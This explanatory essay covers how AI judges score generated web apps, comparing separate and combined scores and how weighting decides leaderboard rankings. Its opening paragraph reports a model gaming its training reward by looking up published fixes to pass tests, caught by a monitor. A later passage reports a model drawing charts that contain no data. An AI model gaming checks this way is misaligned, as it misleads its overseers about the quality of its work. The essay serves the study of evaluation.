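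Models can exploit tests too. When the Qwen developers rewarded a model for passing tests on software repairs, it learned shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. Across three benchmarks, 28.57% of its attempts passed the tests but also triggered a monitor for such behaviour. After the developers penalised these shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without shortcuts rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Replacing a judge that favours polish with tests therefore changes what a model can exploit, but someone still has to check how the model passes them.

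### Scoring looks and function separately

When a judge gives only one overall score, a ring chart can make up for a broken Save button without the reader knowing. Separate scores would show this. They may also make the judge more accurate, as Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*. Their judge gave each web page four scores from 1 to 10 and averaged them. It used a screenshot to rate how well the page met the request and how good it looked, and the code to rate how well the code met the request and how well written it was. The researchers compared this judge with one that saw the screenshot and code together and gave a single score, using 200 WebDev Arena pairs in which the voter had chosen a winner.

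| Result on 200 pairs | Single score | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the vote | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| Judge gives both pages the same score | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Judge disagrees with the vote | 23.0% | 22.0% |

Agreement rose by 43.3% in relative terms, but this overstates the improvement because the single-score judge declared so many draws. If every draw had been settled at random, agreement would have risen from about 63% to 74%. That gain is still worthwhile. The second judge had 40 fewer draws and 42 more agreements, while settling those 40 draws at random would have added only about 20 agreements. The comparison can't show that separating looks from code caused the improvement, because averaging four scores also gives a finer scale than a whole number from 1 to 10.

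The separate scores also showed a decline in code quality that the average hid. Sansford and colleagues had one model criticise a page's appearance and another change the code in response. After three rounds with the smallest code generator, a 14-billion-parameter model, the overall score had risen by 8.7% and the score for looks by 10.4%, but the score for code quality had fallen by 3.2%. Code quality rose by more than 6%, however, with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

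*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the scores separate during training. The models wrote code for slides, posters and dashboards, using a picture from an image generator as a design guide. Each attempt received up to seven scores. Six came from programs that checked, for example, whether the required words appeared, whether anything ran off the page, and whether a chart contained the right data. For the seventh, a model answered about 14 yes-or-no questions about the design.

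Adding such scores together can make one of them irrelevant. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a page contain the right data and score 1 for content, while the rest score 0. Half also look slightly better and score 0.74 for looks, while the rest score 0.66. In a simple sum, getting the data right is worth 1 point and looking better is worth 0.08, so the model learns almost nothing about design. Gao and colleagues instead compared each score with the other attempts at the same request before combining them:

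advantage = average over all scores of (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the standard deviations are 0.5 for content and 0.04 for looks. Either improvement now raises an attempt's score by two standard deviations, so training rewards both equally.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored 75.8 out of 100 for visual quality, compared with 70.7 when the researchers combined the scores first. Correctness was almost the same, at 90.1 and 90.3. Replacing the design questions with a single overall rating reduced visual quality to 68.9.

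Another experiment shows what happens when a model learns mainly to make its pages look like a picture. Of 89 requests that required chart or table data, the original model produced a working chart for 73. After training to reproduce reference designs, it did so for only 15, and often drew something that looked like a chart but contained no data. Further training that rewarded similarity to the image left the number at 8, and rewarding a general visual rating raised it only to 26. Most of the decline came from the first stage of training, and the later rewards failed to reverse it. The model trained with separate scores produced working charts for 80 of the requests.

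In a human study, Gao and colleagues collected 150 questionnaires from 52 people, with three people judging each item. The majority agreed with the automated answers on 93.3% of a sample of visual-quality questions. People judged that the larger AesCode model met 86.5% of content requirements, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5.5, and rated the two about equally attractive. These results support the automated scores, but participants did not compare separate rewards with combined ones, so only the automated scores provide evidence for that difference. The pages were also mostly static designs, and nobody has shown that the method would teach a model to build working controls, such as a Save button.

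### Who chooses the weights

To rank models, a leaderboard must still combine the separate scores into one number, and someone must decide how much each score counts. Critics of separate scores can fairly say that this moves the argument about taste from the judge to whoever sets the weights. Giving every score equal weight, as the formula above does, is also a choice, and it means a slight difference in spacing can count as much as a chart with the wrong data. Adding a second score for design would double design's influence.

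Existing benchmarks give quite different weights to appearance. Half of the checklist items in *ArtifactsBench* concern mainly what the user sees. Appearance makes up four ninths of the total in WebCraftBench. In *The Verification Horizon*, 26% of the checklist items are about visual design and layout, and 38% are about function. None of these weights is obviously right, and people who want a demo for a trade fair should not use the same ones as people who want an app to track their spending for years.

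How a benchmark weights correctness and visual quality can decide which model ranks first. On the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 scored 85.90 for correctness and 66.72 for visual quality when it received only the written request. Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.93 and 73.15. The benchmark gives the two scores equal weight, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

| Weight on visual quality | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Leader |
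|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.1 | 76.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 50% | 76.3 | 75.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| 60% | 74.4 | 75.1 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| 75% | 71.5 | 74.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |

The models swap places in the ranking when visual quality is weighted at about 55%, even though the programs and the judgements of them stay the same. A third of the visual quality score concerns whether the required content is present and complete, and counting that third towards the other score instead would change this threshold.

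The best reply to the objection is that a single score also has weights, but they are hidden. A judge that gives a budgeting app one score has weighed the ring chart against the lost entries, and may weigh them differently for the next app. If the benchmark publishes separate scores, readers who disagree with the weights can easily apply their own, which they can't do with a single score.

The reply is stronger because the weights often make no difference. In 115 of the 136 pairs of models in WebCraftBench, one model was ahead on both looks and usability, so it wins whatever the weights. A leaderboard could mark which positions hold under any reasonable weights and which depend on taste, much as Arena publishes some of its rankings with and without style control. Comparisons of single apps would need more care, because looks and usability conflict more often there.

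### What a grader should report

A company that wants to predict which app people will pick needs to know how often a judge agrees with people on single pairs, with draws shown separately, as well as the human ceiling on that rate and how close the pairs were. In Gao and colleagues' study, the visual score agreed with people's choices 93.8% of the time when two designs had very different scores, but only 66.7% when the scores were within five points of each other. A judge can therefore seem better simply because its test contains easier pairs. The judge should also give looks as much weight as voters do. Agreement with a leaderboard is useful only for predicting how models will rank.

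Someone deciding whether to rely on an app needs to know how often the judge accepts broken software and how often it rejects working software. Suppose 30 of 100 budgeting apps lose entries, and a judge accepts 29% of these and rejects 8% of the working apps. These are about the rates at which GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged single requirements in games. The judge is right about 86% of the apps, but about 12% of the apps it accepts still lose entries. The judge should also list what it tested, so that the user can see whether it reloaded the page to check that entries were saved. An app that loses entries should fail however good it looks, so correctness and appearance should not be combined in a weighted score. Appearance can then decide between the apps that pass.

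During training, a judge usually compares several attempts by one model at the same request. These are likely to be closer in quality than apps by different models, so agreement on an ordinary benchmark may overstate how useful the judge will be. *The Verification Horizon* argues that a judge that selects training examples mainly needs to keep bad ones out, while a judge used for reinforcement learning needs to rank attempts and give them clearly different scores. When judges assessed whole code projects, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 54.5%. Yet the projects that each judge rated at least 8 out of 10 passed almost the same average share of tests (61.5% and 61.1%).

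Developers who train on a judge's scores should also report how each score and program length change over time, and have people or a different judge check the results. Sansford and colleagues report that their refinement method improved the smallest model's pages by up to 17.8%, but the same judge both chose the best version of each page and measured the improvement. Without that selection, the gain after three rounds was 8.7%. Some of the difference may come from pages that only this judge would prefer.
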